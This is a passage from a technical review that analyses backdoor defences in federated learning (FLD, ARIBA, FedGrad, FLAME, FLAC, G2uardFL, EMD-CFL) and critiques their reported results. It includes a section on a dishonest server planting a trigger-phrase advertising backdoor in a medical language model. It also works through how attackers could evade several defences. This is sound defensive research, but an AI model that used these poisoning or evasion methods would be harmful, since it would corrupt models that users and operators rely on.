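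*Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed Federated Layer Detection (FLD), which has one module for scoring layers and another for finding anomalies. For each layer, the scoring module compares the parameters that all clients in the round sent. It compares models rather than updates, but the distances are the same either way, because each update is a client's model minus the same global model.

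The score is the connectivity-based outlier factor (COF), an older method for finding isolated points. COF starts at one client's layer, links it to the nearest other client's, then keeps adding the client nearest to those already linked until it has k neighbours. It averages the lengths of the links, with more weight on the early ones, and divides the result by the neighbours' own averages. A score near 1 means the client is about as close to its neighbours as they are to theirs.

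For example, suppose a layer has one parameter, with values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 for five clients, and k = 2. The last client's links have lengths 6 and 1, weighted 2/3 and 1/3, so its average is 4.33. Its neighbours' averages are 1, so its score is 4.33, and the other clients all score 1. Lin and colleagues reject nearest-neighbour methods because the server would have to choose the number of neighbours without knowing how many clients are malicious. COF also needs this number, and Lin and colleagues do not give the value they used.

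The anomaly module decides which scores are unusual. For each layer ℓ it finds the median score Me_ℓ and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from Me_ℓ. It flags client i's layer if

|s_i^ℓ − Me_ℓ| ≥ 3 · MAD_ℓ

and excludes the client if it has flagged at least half of its layers. The server then averages the remaining models with equal weights.

If seven clients score 0.98, 1.00, 1.02, 1.03, 1.05, 1.10 and 1.60 in a layer, the median is 1.03 and the MAD is 0.03. FLD then flags scores of 0.94 or less and 1.12 or more, so it flags only the last client. One extreme score barely affects the median or the MAD, but it would raise the mean and standard deviation, making that score harder to detect.

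Three MADs are a stricter limit than three standard deviations. For data that follow a bell curve, the MAD has to be multiplied by 1.4826 to match the standard deviation. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) applies this correction, but FLD does not. FLD's limit is therefore about two standard deviations, and each layer test would flag about 4.3% of honest clients. With 20 independent layers, 58% of honest clients would have at least one flagged layer, but almost none would have ten. The vote makes this strict limit usable, but it misses any attacker who stands out in fewer than half of the layers.

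On CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues used a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9 and ten clients per round. They tested two malicious clients with constrain-and-scale, an attack that adds a penalty for looking unusual to the client's training objective, and four with the distributed attack DBA:

| Defence | Constrain-and-scale: attack success | Main-task accuracy | DBA: attack success | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
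| None | 96.70% | 88.04% | 97.27% | 85.55% |
| Krum | 13.94% | 56.82% | 0.00% | 54.12% |
| FLAME | 7.02% | 88.85% | 12.31% | 85.43% |
| FLD | 0.00% | 88.97% | 0.60% | 86.42% |

FLD also reduced attack success to 0.00% for PGD and Neurotoxin. Edge-case attacks, which use rare natural inputs as the trigger instead of an added pattern, still succeeded 7.14% of the time. When the attacker tried to replace the global model in a single round, FLD again reduced attack success to 0.00%, but so did four defences that do not score layers separately. Layer scores seem to matter more when the attacker spreads the backdoor over many rounds.

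The attack success rates of zero are hard to take literally. A model that misclassifies 11% of clean pictures should label at least a few triggered pictures as the attacker's class by accident. In the AlignIns experiments, the model trained with a perfect filter did so 1.78% of the time. Lin and colleagues probably counted successes differently, so their rates aren't comparable with those from other papers. They also report no true-positive or false-positive rates.

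To test whether scoring layers separately helps, Lin and colleagues compared FLD with a version that joins all layers into one long list before applying the same COF and MAD steps. As malicious clients poisoned more of their data, attack success against the whole-model version first rose and then fell, because more poisoning plants the backdoor faster but also makes the update easier to detect. A whole-model check is therefore weakest at moderate poisoning rates, where they found that layer scores help.

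FLD flags a client only if at least half of its layers are anomalous. This worked well in these tests, probably because the malicious clients trained the whole network on poisoned data, which changes many layers. An attacker who confined the backdoor to a few layers would leave the others looking normal and avoid being flagged.

Lin and colleagues also give a proof that training with FLD converges, but it does not support the defence. It assumes a strongly convex training objective, meaning one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which neural networks do not have. The proof also contains an error. It bounds the model's squared distance from the optimum, Z, by

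Z_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ημ) Z_t + ηA

where η is the learning rate, and μ and A are positive constants. If Z_t equals A/μ, the right-hand side is also A/μ, so this inequality cannot show that the distance falls to zero, as the theorem claims.

A private version of FLD hides the models from the server. For each parameter, the server adds the same secret random number to every client's encrypted value, and a second server decrypts the results and computes the scores. The distances between models stay correct because (a + r) − (b + r) = a − b, but this also lets the second server work out the exact difference between any two clients' models.

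### Outliers among the pieces of one layer

A server can also divide a layer further. *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection* (Mi, Sun and colleagues, 2022) does this with ARIBA, a defence that examines one convolutional layer. Such a layer consists of many kernels, small grids of weights that each respond to a local feature such as an edge. ARIBA considers the update to each kernel separately and looks for clients with many unusual kernel updates.

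The server first subtracts the average of all clients' updates from each update, which leaves only the differences between clients. It then collects the fragments M_{i,j}, where i is the client and j the kernel, and computes each fragment's Mahalanobis distance from the mean fragment M̄:

d_{i,j} = √((M_{i,j} − M̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (M_{i,j} − M̄))

The matrix Σ records how much each entry varies across all fragments and how the entries vary together. The formula uses Σ to measure distance relative to normal variation. If one entry usually varies by 1 and another, unrelated entry by 10, a deviation of 2 in the first gives a distance of 2, while a deviation of 10 in the second gives a distance of 1.

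In ARIBA, the server estimates the number of malicious clients, k̃, and marks the k̃ · m largest of these distances as outliers, where m is the number of kernels, so there is no fixed limit. It then counts each client's outliers and removes the k̃ clients with the most. With 50 clients, 64 kernels and k̃ = 10, it would mark 640 of 3,200 distances, an average of 12.8 per client, so a client with 60 outliers would clearly stand out.

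Mi and colleagues tested ARIBA with five malicious clients among 50 and an estimate of ten. They waited until the model had nearly converged and then had each malicious client multiply its update by ten, so that together they replaced the global model. The triggers were specific mislabelled pictures, a bright pixel pattern, or a natural feature such as a car being green:

| Trigger | Attack success without defence | Attack success with ARIBA | Main-task accuracy without defence | Main-task accuracy with ARIBA |
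|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific pictures | 90% | 13% | 88.87% | 90.01% |
| Pixel pattern | 83% | 0% | 98.85% | 99.24% |
| Natural feature | 67% | 23% | 71.30% | 72.94% |

ARIBA removed every malicious client in all three tests, so the remaining attack "successes" are ordinary mistakes by the model. Each rate is based on only 30 pictures, so 23% is seven pictures.

Updates ten times their natural size are easy to detect, and Mi and colleagues note that checking the length of the whole update also stopped all three attacks. They argue that attackers can evade a length check by penalising length during training, and ARIBA still removed all malicious clients that did so. It missed some when the attacker scaled the updates much less, although the backdoor was then weak too. Mi and colleagues also assume that honest clients have roughly consistent data, so their results provide little evidence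 about the non-IID case.

Mi and colleagues also report a "confidence", defined as the number of outliers that belong to malicious clients divided by k̃ · m. With five malicious clients and an estimate of k̃ = 10, it cannot exceed 0.5, even if every malicious fragment is an outlier. The reported values are between 0.79 and 0.95, so they must have been calculated differently.

ARIBA's biggest practical weakness is the estimate k̃. ARIBA leaves some malicious clients in if k̃ is too low and removes honest ones if it is too high. It also removes k̃ clients when there is no attack. In the default setting, it excludes five of the 45 honest clients when it catches all the attackers, and ten of 50 in a clean round. Mi and colleagues found that this hardly affected accuracy, although it could reduce accuracy more with non-IID data.

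ARIBA uses a layer in the middle of the network by default. Mi and colleagues also caught the attackers using other layers, but the separation was clearest in the middle. They left the reason as an open question.

### FedGrad and the final layer

The final layer of a classifier has an unusually clear connection to the training labels. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers R, its representation. The final layer has one row of weights for each class. It multiplies each row by R and adds a constant, called the bias, to get a score for that class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities p. With the usual training error, cross-entropy, the gradient for the row of class r is

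(p_r − y_r) R

where y_r is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all others. Training moves the weights against the gradient. It therefore adds a multiple of R to the row of the labelled class and subtracts multiples of R from all the other rows.

Suppose a picture shows a ship and a red square, and an attacker has labelled the picture "automobile". Let its representation be R = (1, 2), and let the model give probabilities of 0.2 for cat, 0.7 for ship and 0.1 for automobile. The final layer's gradients are (0.2, 0.4) for the cat row, (0.7, 1.4) for the ship row and (−0.9, −1.8) for the automobile row. A training step makes the automobile row respond more strongly to this representation and the ship row less strongly. A client that repeats this on thousands of pictures leaves a pattern in the final layer that reflects its labels.

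Nguyen, Wong and colleagues (2023) base their FedGrad defence on this pattern. They expect malicious clients to have similar final layers because those clients train on the same false labels, while the final layers of honest clients with non-IID data should differ. FedGrad applies two filters and then clears some of the clients they flagged.

The "soft" filter compares each client's final-layer weights W_i with the average W_* of all clients in the round:

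c_i = cos(W_i − W_*, G_*)

G_* is the average final-layer gradient, which points opposite to the clients' average update. FedGrad rescales the scores in each round to run from 0 to 1, then averages each client's scores over all the rounds it took part in. It flags every client whose score is above the median or 0.5, whichever is lower.

The score is positive when a client has moved less far than the average in the direction the clients share. An honest client could also get a positive score if the model already fits its data well. Nguyen and colleagues describe the score as a way to find clients that are suspiciously close to the average, but a cosine does not measure closeness.

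After a set number of rounds, the server adds a "hard" filter. It sums each class's row of the final-layer gradient, which in the example gives 0.6 for cat, 2.1 for ship and −2.7 for automobile, and keeps the bias gradients as a second list. It computes the cosine similarity of these lists for every pair of clients, averages the similarities over past rounds, and uses k-means to divide the clients into two groups. To decide which group is honest, it finds the client whose model has the smallest distance to its K − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where K is the number of clients in the round and f is the estimated number of malicious ones. This test, taken from Krum, uses the whole model, so FedGrad does not rely entirely on the final layer.

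The server still accepts an update from a client flagged by either filter if the client's average score is above 0.75. A client receives 0.25 points for each round in which it is flagged and 1 point for each round in which it is not. A malicious client can therefore raise its average by behaving honestly before it attacks. If it goes unflagged for three rounds and is flagged when it attacks in the fourth, its average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.25)/4 = 0.81, so the server accepts the malicious update.

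Nguyen and colleagues tested FedGrad mainly on edge-case attacks, with a quarter of all clients malicious. On CIFAR-10, the basic attack succeeded 71.43% of the time without a defence, 12.76% with Krum and 5.10% with FedGrad, which kept main-task accuracy at 84.62%. On EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, FedGrad lowered attack success from 95.02% to 7.98%, while Krum and FLAME left it above 95%. Against DBA on CIFAR-10, FedGrad lowered attack success from 69.29% to 5.78%.

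They also ran the components separately on CIFAR-10:

| Version | Attack success | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft filter alone | 48.17% | 95% | 36% |
| Hard filter alone | 76.04% | 68% | 35% |
| Both filters | 2.99% | 100% | 43% |
| Full FedGrad | 2.54% | 100% | 30% |

The soft filter caught 95% of malicious clients, yet the backdoor worked almost half the time. A defence may need to catch nearly every malicious update, because the few it misses can preserve the backdoor.

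The soft filter's false-positive rate is high because its limit is never above the median, so it flags at least half of the clients in every round. With ten clients, of whom 2.5 are malicious on average, it must flag at least 2.5 of the 7.5 honest ones, or 33%, even if it ranks every malicious client at the top. Full FedGrad still excluded 30% of honest clients, so nearly half of the clients it removed were honest. When Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) re-ran the method in *FedBlock*, it again caught all malicious clients and wrongly flagged about a third of honest ones.

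A check of only the final layer can also miss some attacks. Summing each row discards the information about which features the client connected to a label, so an honest client with many pictures of automobiles and a malicious client with many red squares labelled "automobile" can have similar sums.

The final layer also does not directly record changes in earlier layers. An attacker could train honestly, keep the final layer, and then change only the earlier layers until a picture with a red square has the same representation as an automobile. The final layer would then label the picture "automobile", though its weights would look like an honest client's. Abacha and colleagues instead score the network's middle and deeper layers, because these carry information about both the trigger's features and the label.

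### Clients that check the server

Clients can also use layer sizes to check the server. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a dishonest server plants a backdoor in a language model that answers medical, legal or mental-health questions. The server reconstructs samples of the clients' training text from their updates, adds a trigger phrase and an advertisement to some of the samples, and trains the final model on the result just before releasing it. The model then recommends the advertiser's clinic, for example, when a user asks for one.

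In this test, clients keep the global models from earlier rounds. When a new one arrives, they measure how much the first five and last five transformer layers (the repeated blocks that make up a language model) have changed since the previous model. They compare this change with 20 randomly chosen changes from past rounds and raise an alarm if it falls outside the past range. The test needs no honest majority, because clients compare the server's model with earlier global models. It also works with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates but not the global model.

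On a medical dataset, the dishonest server's change had a size of 0.419, which is 2.9 times the honest-round average of 0.144. On a mental-health dataset, the sizes were 0.386 and 0.152, a ratio of 2.5, although Zhu and colleagues give it as 2.4. They report one size for all ten layers together, so it is unclear whether individual layers would have given a clearer signal.

They don't report how often the check raises false alarms. If an honest change were equally likely to take any rank among the 20 past ones, it would have a 2/21 chance, or 9.5%, of falling outside their range. If ten layers were tested separately and were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would rise to 63%, so clients would have the same problem as the server in combining results across layers. Given the ratios in this test, it would probably be more practical to raise an alarm only for changes at least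 twice the usual size.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited against a server that adapts. The server could keep the change small by adding a penalty during the malicious training, or send decoy changes in earlier rounds so that a large one no longer looks unusual.

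## Grouping clients by the similarity of their updates

Most of the scores described so far measure how far a client is from the others, which treats the honest clients as a single group. With non-IID data they may form several groups, for example if some phones hold mostly pictures of ships and others mostly pictures of animals. Clustering groups clients with similar updates.

Defences use these groups in two ways. Some try to isolate suspicious clients and exclude them from the average, which requires the server to decide which clients are malicious. Others group clients with similar data, so that the server can compare each client with others in its group or train a separate model for each group. With separate models, the server doesn't have to identify malicious clients, but the attacker stays in the system.

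### Density-based clustering with six clients

The best-known clustering method, k-means, needs the number of clusters in advance. A server that asks for two clusters gets two even when nobody is attacking, and it loses honest clients if it then discards the smaller one. An attacker can also exploit the fixed number. In *FLAME*'s example, some of the attacker's clients send random models as decoys. K-means puts the decoys in one cluster and all the other clients, including those with the backdoor, in the other.

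FLAME therefore uses HDBSCAN, a method that looks for dense regions and needs neither a number of clusters nor a maximum distance between their members. Here are invented cosine distances between six clients, of which E and F are malicious:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.10 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
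| D | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.08 |
| F | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0 |

1. HDBSCAN connects all the clients with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree. Here the links are E–F (0.08), A–B (0.10), B–C (0.12), C–D (0.15) and D–E (0.45). It skips A–C because A and C are already connected through B.
2. It merges clients in order of link length. This produces the groups {E, F}, {A, B}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, C, D} and finally all six clients.
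3. It keeps as candidates only the groups that reach a minimum size. FLAME sets this to N/2 + 1 for N clients, which is four here, so the candidates are {A, B, C, D} and the group of all six.
4. It gives each candidate a stability value, based on the length of the link that completed it and the number of clients it covers, and returns the candidate with the most even density. {A, B, C, D} is complete at 0.15, and nobody else joins until 0.45, so it is the natural choice.
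5. It labels everyone outside the chosen group as noise. The server excludes E and F.

With a minimum size of two, {E, F} would also have formed a cluster, and the server would have needed another rule to decide which cluster to trust. FLAME avoids this by requiring a cluster to contain more than half the clients, so only one can exist. This requirement also helps against several backdoors at once, because malicious clients don't have to resemble each other to count as noise. In a test with 40 malicious clients among 100, the defence blocked the attack completely, whether the attackers shared one backdoor or split into groups with up to eight different ones.

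A weakness is that each merge depends only on the distance between the two groups' closest members. If a seventh client lay 0.16 from both D and E, the malicious pair would join the honest group almost as soon as that group was complete.

### FLAME's three steps

FLAME combines the cluster filter with clipping and random noise. The filter is meant to remove updates that point in an unusual direction, clipping shortens unusually long updates, and the noise is meant to remove whatever remains of the backdoor.

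*FLAME* computes the cosine distances between the clients' whole models θ_i, not between their updates, so the length of an update affects the result. The paper argues that an attacker can't influence the filter by scaling up its update, because cosine distance ignores length, but this reasoning applies only to distances between updates. Suppose two updates are perpendicular to each other and to the global model, and each is a tenth as long as the global model. The cosine distance between the resulting models is 1 − 1/1.01, or about 0.01. If one client multiplies its update by ten, the distance rises to about 0.30. Exaggerated updates should therefore be easier to detect than the argument implies, while an attacker who shrinks its update moves closer to the honest clients.

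FLAME clips updates in the same way as AlignIns, but its limit S is the median length of all the updates, including those that the filter has excluded. With an honest majority, the attacker cannot push this median above the range of honest lengths. The server averages the clipped models and adds an independent random number to every parameter, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation

σ = λS, where λ = (1/ε) √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

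The formula for λ comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a result can reveal about the data behind it. Its parameters ε and δ limit how much the probability of any outcome can change when the data change:

Pr[outcome with data D₁] ≤ e^ε · Pr[outcome with data D₂] + δ

A small ε means that training on clean data and training on poisoned data produce almost the same model. *FLAME* uses this to prove that enough noise makes a model "backdoor-free", but its experiments set ε to 3,705 for images, 395 for network traffic and 4,191 for text. A factor of e^3705 permits practically any difference between the clean and the poisoned model, so the theorem guarantees nothing at these settings. The part of the proof that links clustering and clipping to lower noise also covers only linear models.

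The noise is small in each parameter but large in total. For images, λ is 0.001 and the network has about 2.7 million parameters, so the noise has a typical length of 0.001 × √2,700,000 × S, or about 1.6 times the longest update that clipping allows. The noise is spread equally over all directions, so in any one direction, including the backdoor's, it is only about a thousandth of S.

In one experiment, the attackers tried to make a model that detects malware in the traffic of household devices accept that traffic as normal. 40 of 100 clients were malicious:

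| Noise σ | Measure | Noise alone | Noise and filter | Noise, filter and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Attack success | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | Main-task accuracy | 100% | 80.5% | 100% |
| 0.10 | Attack success | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | Main-task accuracy | 54.2% | 66.1% | 87.6% |

Without filtering and clipping, the server needs ten times as much noise to stop the backdoor, and accuracy falls to 54.2%. This is good evidence for combining the three steps. Oddly, though, adding the filter at the lower noise level reduced accuracy to 80.5%, and adding clipping then restored it.

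On CIFAR-10, the full defence gave these results:

| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, FLAME | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale | 81.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
| DBA | 93.8% | 3.2% | 57.4% | 76.2% |
| Edge-case | 42.8% | 4.0% | 84.3% | 79.3% |
| PGD | 56.1% | 0.5% | 68.8% | 65.1% |

*FLAME* reports that main-task accuracy fell by less than 0.4% in all experiments, but the table shows drops of 5.0 points under the edge-case attack and 3.7 points under PGD.

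The filter contributes less to these results than one might expect. On CIFAR-10, only 23.8% of the clients it excluded were malicious, a share that *FLAME* calls the "true-positive rate", and 13.8% of the clients it accepted were malicious. The majority rule makes such errors likely, because HDBSCAN can select a compact group of just over half the clients and exclude honest clients at its edges. With 100 clients, the rule permits up to 49 exclusions, and if FLAME made that many, about 37 of the excluded clients were honest.

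### When no group reaches a majority

FLAME's rule assumes that the honest clients form one group. For example, 20 clients might consist of four attackers and 16 honest clients, nine with one kind of data and seven with another. A group needs at least 20/2 + 1 = 11 members to qualify, so none of the three is large enough.

HDBSCAN doesn't stop at this point or reject everyone. It keeps merging over longer distances, and the smallest candidate depends on which two groups lie closest together:

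| Groups that merge first | Clients in the smallest candidate | Honest clients left out | Malicious share of the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine honest and seven honest | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Nine honest and four attackers | 13 | 7 | 31% |
| Seven honest and four attackers | 11 | 9 | 36% |

The only other candidate is the final merge of all 20 clients, which always qualifies and leaves the malicious share at 20%. HDBSCAN chooses between the two by their stability values. In the third case, the attackers and the smaller honest group together have exactly the 11 members required. If HDBSCAN selects that cluster, the server discards the larger honest group and nearly doubles the attackers' weight in the average.

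An attacker can try to cause this. A merge depends only on the closest pair, so one malicious client has to get close to one of the seven, and the other three malicious clients have to stay close to the first. Training on data like the seven clients' data might be enough.

Something similar happened in one of FLAME's tests, with 80 malicious clients among 200. Each malicious client poisoned a different share of its data, between 5% and 20%, so that their models filled the gap between the honest group and the heavily poisoned models. The reported rates imply that the filter accepted all 80 attackers and about 40 honest clients, and excluded the other 80 honest ones. Attackers therefore rose from 40% of all clients to 67% of those accepted, and the backdoor worked every time when the filter was used alone. The full defence caught only about five attackers but reduced attack success to 0%. Nearly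 all of that reduction came from clipping and noise, perhaps because lightly poisoned models carry a weak backdoor.

FLAME also accepted every model when exactly half the clients were malicious. This fits the account above, since each group of N/2 clients is one short of the minimum cluster size and only a cluster containing all the clients qualifies.

FedSurrogate drops the majority requirement and trusts the largest cluster, which can exclude many honest clients. In the example, the server would keep the nine honest clients and exclude the attackers, but it would also exclude the other seven honest clients, a false-positive rate of 44%. If the honest clients split further, the attackers can form the largest cluster. With five attackers and honest groups of four, four, four and three, the server would trust only the attackers, even though 75% of the clients are honest.

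Both rules need a server that sees every update. Decentralised learning has no server, and participants exchange models directly with their neighbours. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) notes that clustering is weaker in this setting because each participant sees only the few updates from its neighbours.

### FLAC's coarse and fine clustering

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Multi-Granularity Clustering Approach for Federated Backdoor Defense with the Adam Optimizer*, presented a defence called FLAC at the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI in 2025. It runs two clustering methods on the same distances and excludes every client that either one flags. The distance between clients i and j is

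H_ij = a(1 − cos(w_i, w_j)) + (1 − a)(1 − cos(v_i, v_j))

Here w_i is the client's model with its output layer weighted more heavily, for example by a factor of 1.5, and v_i is the change in its model over recent rounds. The relative weight of the two is set by a, which is between 0 and 1.

The coarse method builds a minimum spanning tree, as HDBSCAN does, and cuts its longest link. This always splits the clients into two groups, and FLAC flags the one whose members are closer together. Yuan and colleagues assume that attackers resemble one another more than honest clients do, because they share a goal. In the example with groups of nine, seven and four, this works if the four attackers lie far from everyone else. If they lie close to the group of seven, the longest link may separate both groups from the group of nine. The group of nine is then probably the tighter one, so FLAC would flag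 nine honest clients.

The fine method is DBSCAN, the predecessor of HDBSCAN, which joins clients that lie within a fixed distance of each other. FLAC sets this distance so that 60% of all pairs of clients fall within it. If all clients end up in one cluster, the algorithm flags none of them as attackers. Otherwise, it flags clients based on which cluster varies most.

The 60% setting limits how many attackers the fine method can separate. Twenty clients form 190 pairs, so 114 of them count as close. With 16 honest clients and four attackers, 126 pairs lie within one group or the other, so the two groups can stay separate. With 14 honest clients and six attackers, only 106 pairs do, so at least eight of the close pairs must contain one honest client and one attacker, and DBSCAN will usually merge the groups. For any number of clients, the limit is a malicious share of about 28%. Yuan and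 colleagues say they added the coarse method because density-based clustering tends to fail when there are many attackers.

A safeguard switches the filter off when the filter flags more than half the clients, on the grounds that such a result is unrealistic. An attacker who can cause enough false alarms could therefore disable the filter.

The two methods catch some different attackers. On a dataset of electricity-use records, the coarse method found 170 attackers over the course of training and the fine method found 165. Both methods found 122 of the same attackers, so together they found 213. Across eight time-series datasets, FLAC rejected more than 90% of attackers.

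Yuan and colleagues also removed parts of the defence one at a time and averaged the accuracy on those eight datasets:

| Version | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full FLAC | 63.15% |
| Without clipping | 61.51% |
| Without the fine method | 50.31% |
| With ordinary gradient descent instead of Adam | 46.70% |
| Without the coarse method | 40.35% |

Adam is a training algorithm that adapts the step size for each parameter. Yuan and colleagues use it to make clients' updates less noisy and so easier to compare. But the 16-point loss without it may have little to do with detecting attackers, because in their experiments Adam also trained the model faster and to a higher accuracy.

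The larger problem is that the FLAC results include only accuracy, not attack success. On CIFAR-10, mislabelled training data reduced accuracy from 89.20% to 44.19%, and FLAC restored it to 88.43%. Unlike a backdoor, an attack that halves accuracy is easy to notice. These experiments show that FLAC can repair obvious damage, but not whether a hidden backdoor would survive it.

### G2uardFL's graph of clients

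The cosine distance between two whole models reduces millions of parameters to one number. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2023) argue in *G2uardFL* that this loses too much information, especially for text models, where much of the model consists of entries for individual words. Their defence instead describes each client with a short list of statistics calculated from its model and its update, then builds a graph whose nodes are clients and whose links represent the similarities between them.

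A graph convolutional network, a neural network for graph data, combines each client's statistics with those of the clients it links to. The simplest version averages them, so if a client has the value 1 for some statistic and its two neighbours have 3 and 5, its new value is 3. Linked clients become more alike, which makes the clusters easier to separate. This could also help an attacker that links itself to honest clients, because its values would move towards theirs.

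The number of clusters can change from round to round, as it must when the server draws clients at random. G2uardFL uses cluster size and a "benign score" that each client builds up over time to decide which clusters are malicious. This makes it less dependent on the largest cluster in any one round. But the server must recognise returning clients, and an attacker might earn a good score by behaving honestly first, as in the FedGrad example.

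G2uardFL also uses the updates from clients it rejects. It averages the benign clusters into one model and the malicious clusters into another, then pushes the global model away from the malicious average. This is meant to remove a backdoor that entered in earlier rounds, which filtering alone cannot do.

With 25% of clients malicious on CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 10.61% and main-task accuracy of 73.05%. The best competing defence reached 19.54% accuracy, close to the 10% expected from random guessing, so it is a weak baseline. The attack success rate may also be more than ordinary errors would produce, because a model that misclassifies 27% of clean images would assign each of the nine wrong labels about 3% of the time if its errors were evenly spread.

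### Comparing clients with similar data

Clustering can also make comparisons fairer. Suppose a defence gives each client a score. Twelve honest clients with pictures of animals score about 0.60, five honest clients with pictures of ships score about 0.30, and an attacker with pictures of ships scores 0.40. The median across all clients is 0.60, so the honest ship clients look more suspicious than the attacker. Among the ship clients alone, the median is 0.30 and the attacker's score is the furthest from it.

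*BoBa* (2024) applies this idea by inferring how the clients' data are distributed to improve backdoor detection. The server can't see the data, but the final layer has one row of weights for each class, and the changes in these rows roughly indicate how often each label occurs.

A malicious client's false labels also affect the update that the server uses to group clients, so the server may compare a client that relabels pictures as automobiles with honest clients that really have many automobiles. The detection test then has to find the difference in the layers before the final one.

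Smaller groups also make an honest majority harder to guarantee, because it now has to hold in every group. Four attackers make up only 20% of 20 clients, but they are a majority in a group with three honest clients. An attacker who knows how the server forms groups could choose training data that place all the attacker's clients in one small group.

### Separate models for separate groups

Clustered federated learning trains a separate global model for each group of clients. Researchers developed it to improve accuracy rather than security, because a single model can perform poorly for some clients when their data differ. Most versions group clients by the distance between their parameters or gradients, or by which of several models fits each client's data best.

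*Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions* (Zhang, Williams and Toni, 2025) compares the clients' data more directly. An embedding is a network's internal representation of an input. The paper's method, EMD-CFL, uses the earth mover's distance to measure how far apart two clients' embeddings are. This is the smallest average distance that the points in one set have to move to match the other set. If one client's embeddings are 1, 2 and 3 and another's are 2, 3 and 4, each point moves by 1, so the distance is 1.

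For each pair of clients, the method works as follows:

1. The two clients exchange the parts of their models that compute embeddings, and each client embeds its own data with both models.
2. They scramble the embeddings with a random projection that is unknown to the server but nearly preserves distances, and send the server the results.
3. Each client also sends a reference distance τ between its own training data and a part it has set aside. This shows how much two samples from the same source normally differ.
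4. The server calculates the earth mover's distance between the two clients under each model and subtracts the reference distance of the client that supplied the model. It links the clients only if both results are below a limit, usually 0.025.

If the distances are 0.060 and 0.055 and both reference distances are 0.050, the differences are 0.010 and 0.005, and the server links the clients. Clients with exactly the same links share a model.

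Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the difference between two clients' gradients in the final part of the network is at most a constant times the distance between the clients' embeddings. Clients with similar embeddings therefore have similar gradients. But the analysis assumes that the same correct labels apply to everyone, and a client that mislabels its data breaks that assumption.

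Grouping added about 9% to the training time. Every pair of clients has to exchange models, so the method suits a few dozen hospitals better than millions of phones.

### Backdoor tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues tested whether grouping can protect honest clients from others with similar but manipulated data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they divided 30 clients into three equal groups. The target clients had digits in a uniform green, the second group had green digits whose shade depended on the digit, and the third had purple digits. On CIFAR-10, they used 15 clients. The targets had clean pictures from five classes, the second group had pictures from the same classes with a 3×3 patch whose colour depended on the class, and the third had pictures from the other five classes.

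A model trained on the second group's data can learn to read the shade or the patch instead of the picture. The test changes this feature to cause a mistake and measures how often the target clients' model still gives the correct answer, so a high number is good. The table compares some of the methods, with "known groups" for a version in which the experimenters assigned clients to the correct groups by hand:

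| Method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, manipulated | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all (FedAvg) | 97.19% | 88.49% | 92.17% | 35.07% |
| IFCA | 98.54% | 98.15% | 97.62% | 77.69% |
| FlexCFL | 39.51% | 35.46% | 76.39% | 29.83% |
| CFLGP | 98.34% | 98.27% | 76.42% | 35.19% |
| EMD-CFL | 98.40% | 98.30% | 97.84% | 97.73% |
| Known groups | 98.37% | 98.27% | 97.89% | 97.63% |

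IFCA groups clients by which model fits their data best, while FlexCFL and CFLGP group them by parameters or gradients. EMD-CFL found the correct groups on both datasets and performed as well as the version with known groups. On CIFAR-10 it was the only method to find them, even though Zhang and colleagues gave the competing methods the correct number of groups or tuned their limits to get as close to that number as possible.

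Several methods fail to separate the clients at the start of training, so manipulated updates are averaged into the targets' model before the groups split. FlexCFL had found the correct groups on MNIST by the end of training but not in the first round, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 51 points across runs. CFLGP achieved good final results on MNIST without the embedding method, but it requires the number of groups as an input. EMD-CFL compares each pair of clients once, the first time both are available, so it separates the clients from the first round if all of them are present.

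Zhang and colleagues conclude that assigning each client to a single group seems necessary for protection, but their own results leave some doubt. FedProx, which trains one model for all clients and penalises them for moving far from it, classified 89.94% of manipulated CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

The tests are also easier than a real attack in that the clients with manipulated data follow the protocol and report their embeddings truthfully. A malicious client could calculate its embeddings from clean pictures to join the targets' group, then train on poisoned pictures. The distance depends on the pictures rather than their labels, so an attacker who mislabels ordinary pictures without adding a trigger would probably be harder to separate.

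When separation works, it protects the other groups without requiring the server to identify the attacker or assume that most clients are honest. In the CIFAR-10 test, a third of the clients had manipulated data, and the targets were unaffected. But the manipulated group still gets its own model, trained entirely on pictures with the patch, and anyone who uses that model remains exposed.

Grouping attackers together does no harm if the group contains only attackers. If honest clients are placed there because their data are similar, they are worse off than if all clients shared one model. Four attackers among 20 clients supply a fifth of a shared model's updates, but in a group with two honest clients they supply two thirds. A server could also check for backdoors within each group, but in that group any test that assumes most updates are honest would favour the attackers' updates.

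## Choosing which layers to check, then clustering on them

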